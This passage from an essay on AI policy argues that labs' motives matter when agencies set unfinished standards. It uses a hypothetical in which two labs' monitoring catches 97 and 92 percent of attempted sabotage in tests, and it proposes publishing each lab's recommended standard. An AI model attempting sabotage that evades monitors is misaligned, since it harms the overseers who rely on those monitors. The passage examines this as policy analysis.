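Once a rule is finished, the motives of the people who asked for it are mostly irrelevant. If Congress required a 90-day wait and officials enforced it, every covered lab would wait 90 days, regardless of what Amodei had hoped to gain. The ozone treaty worked even though DuPont expected to profit from it. A legislator can tell from a bill's text which companies it covers, what it delays and who pays for it.

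But the strongest proposals of 2026 are unfinished. Amodei's pacing principle leaves an agency to choose the capability levels and the safeguards for each, and the agency will need advice from people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the labs. Suppose that, in tests, lab A's monitoring catches 97 percent of attempted sabotage and lab B's catches 92 percent. A standard of 90 percent would stop neither lab, 95 percent would stop only lab B, and 99 percent would stop both. If lab A recommends 95 percent, its reasons matter a great deal, because the agency may have no independent way to tell whether that is safe enough.

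Motive also matters for whatever a company does voluntarily. The company decides how long the 14-day period lasts, what to show its evaluators, and whether to keep supporting a bill after legislators change it. No law yet requires labs to give evaluators all the access they promised, and thezvi says labs are already limiting that access.

An agency could rely less on companies' good intentions by publishing the standard each company recommends and how that company's own models would fare under it. A company would be more believable if its own models failed the standard it recommended than if only its rivals' models did.
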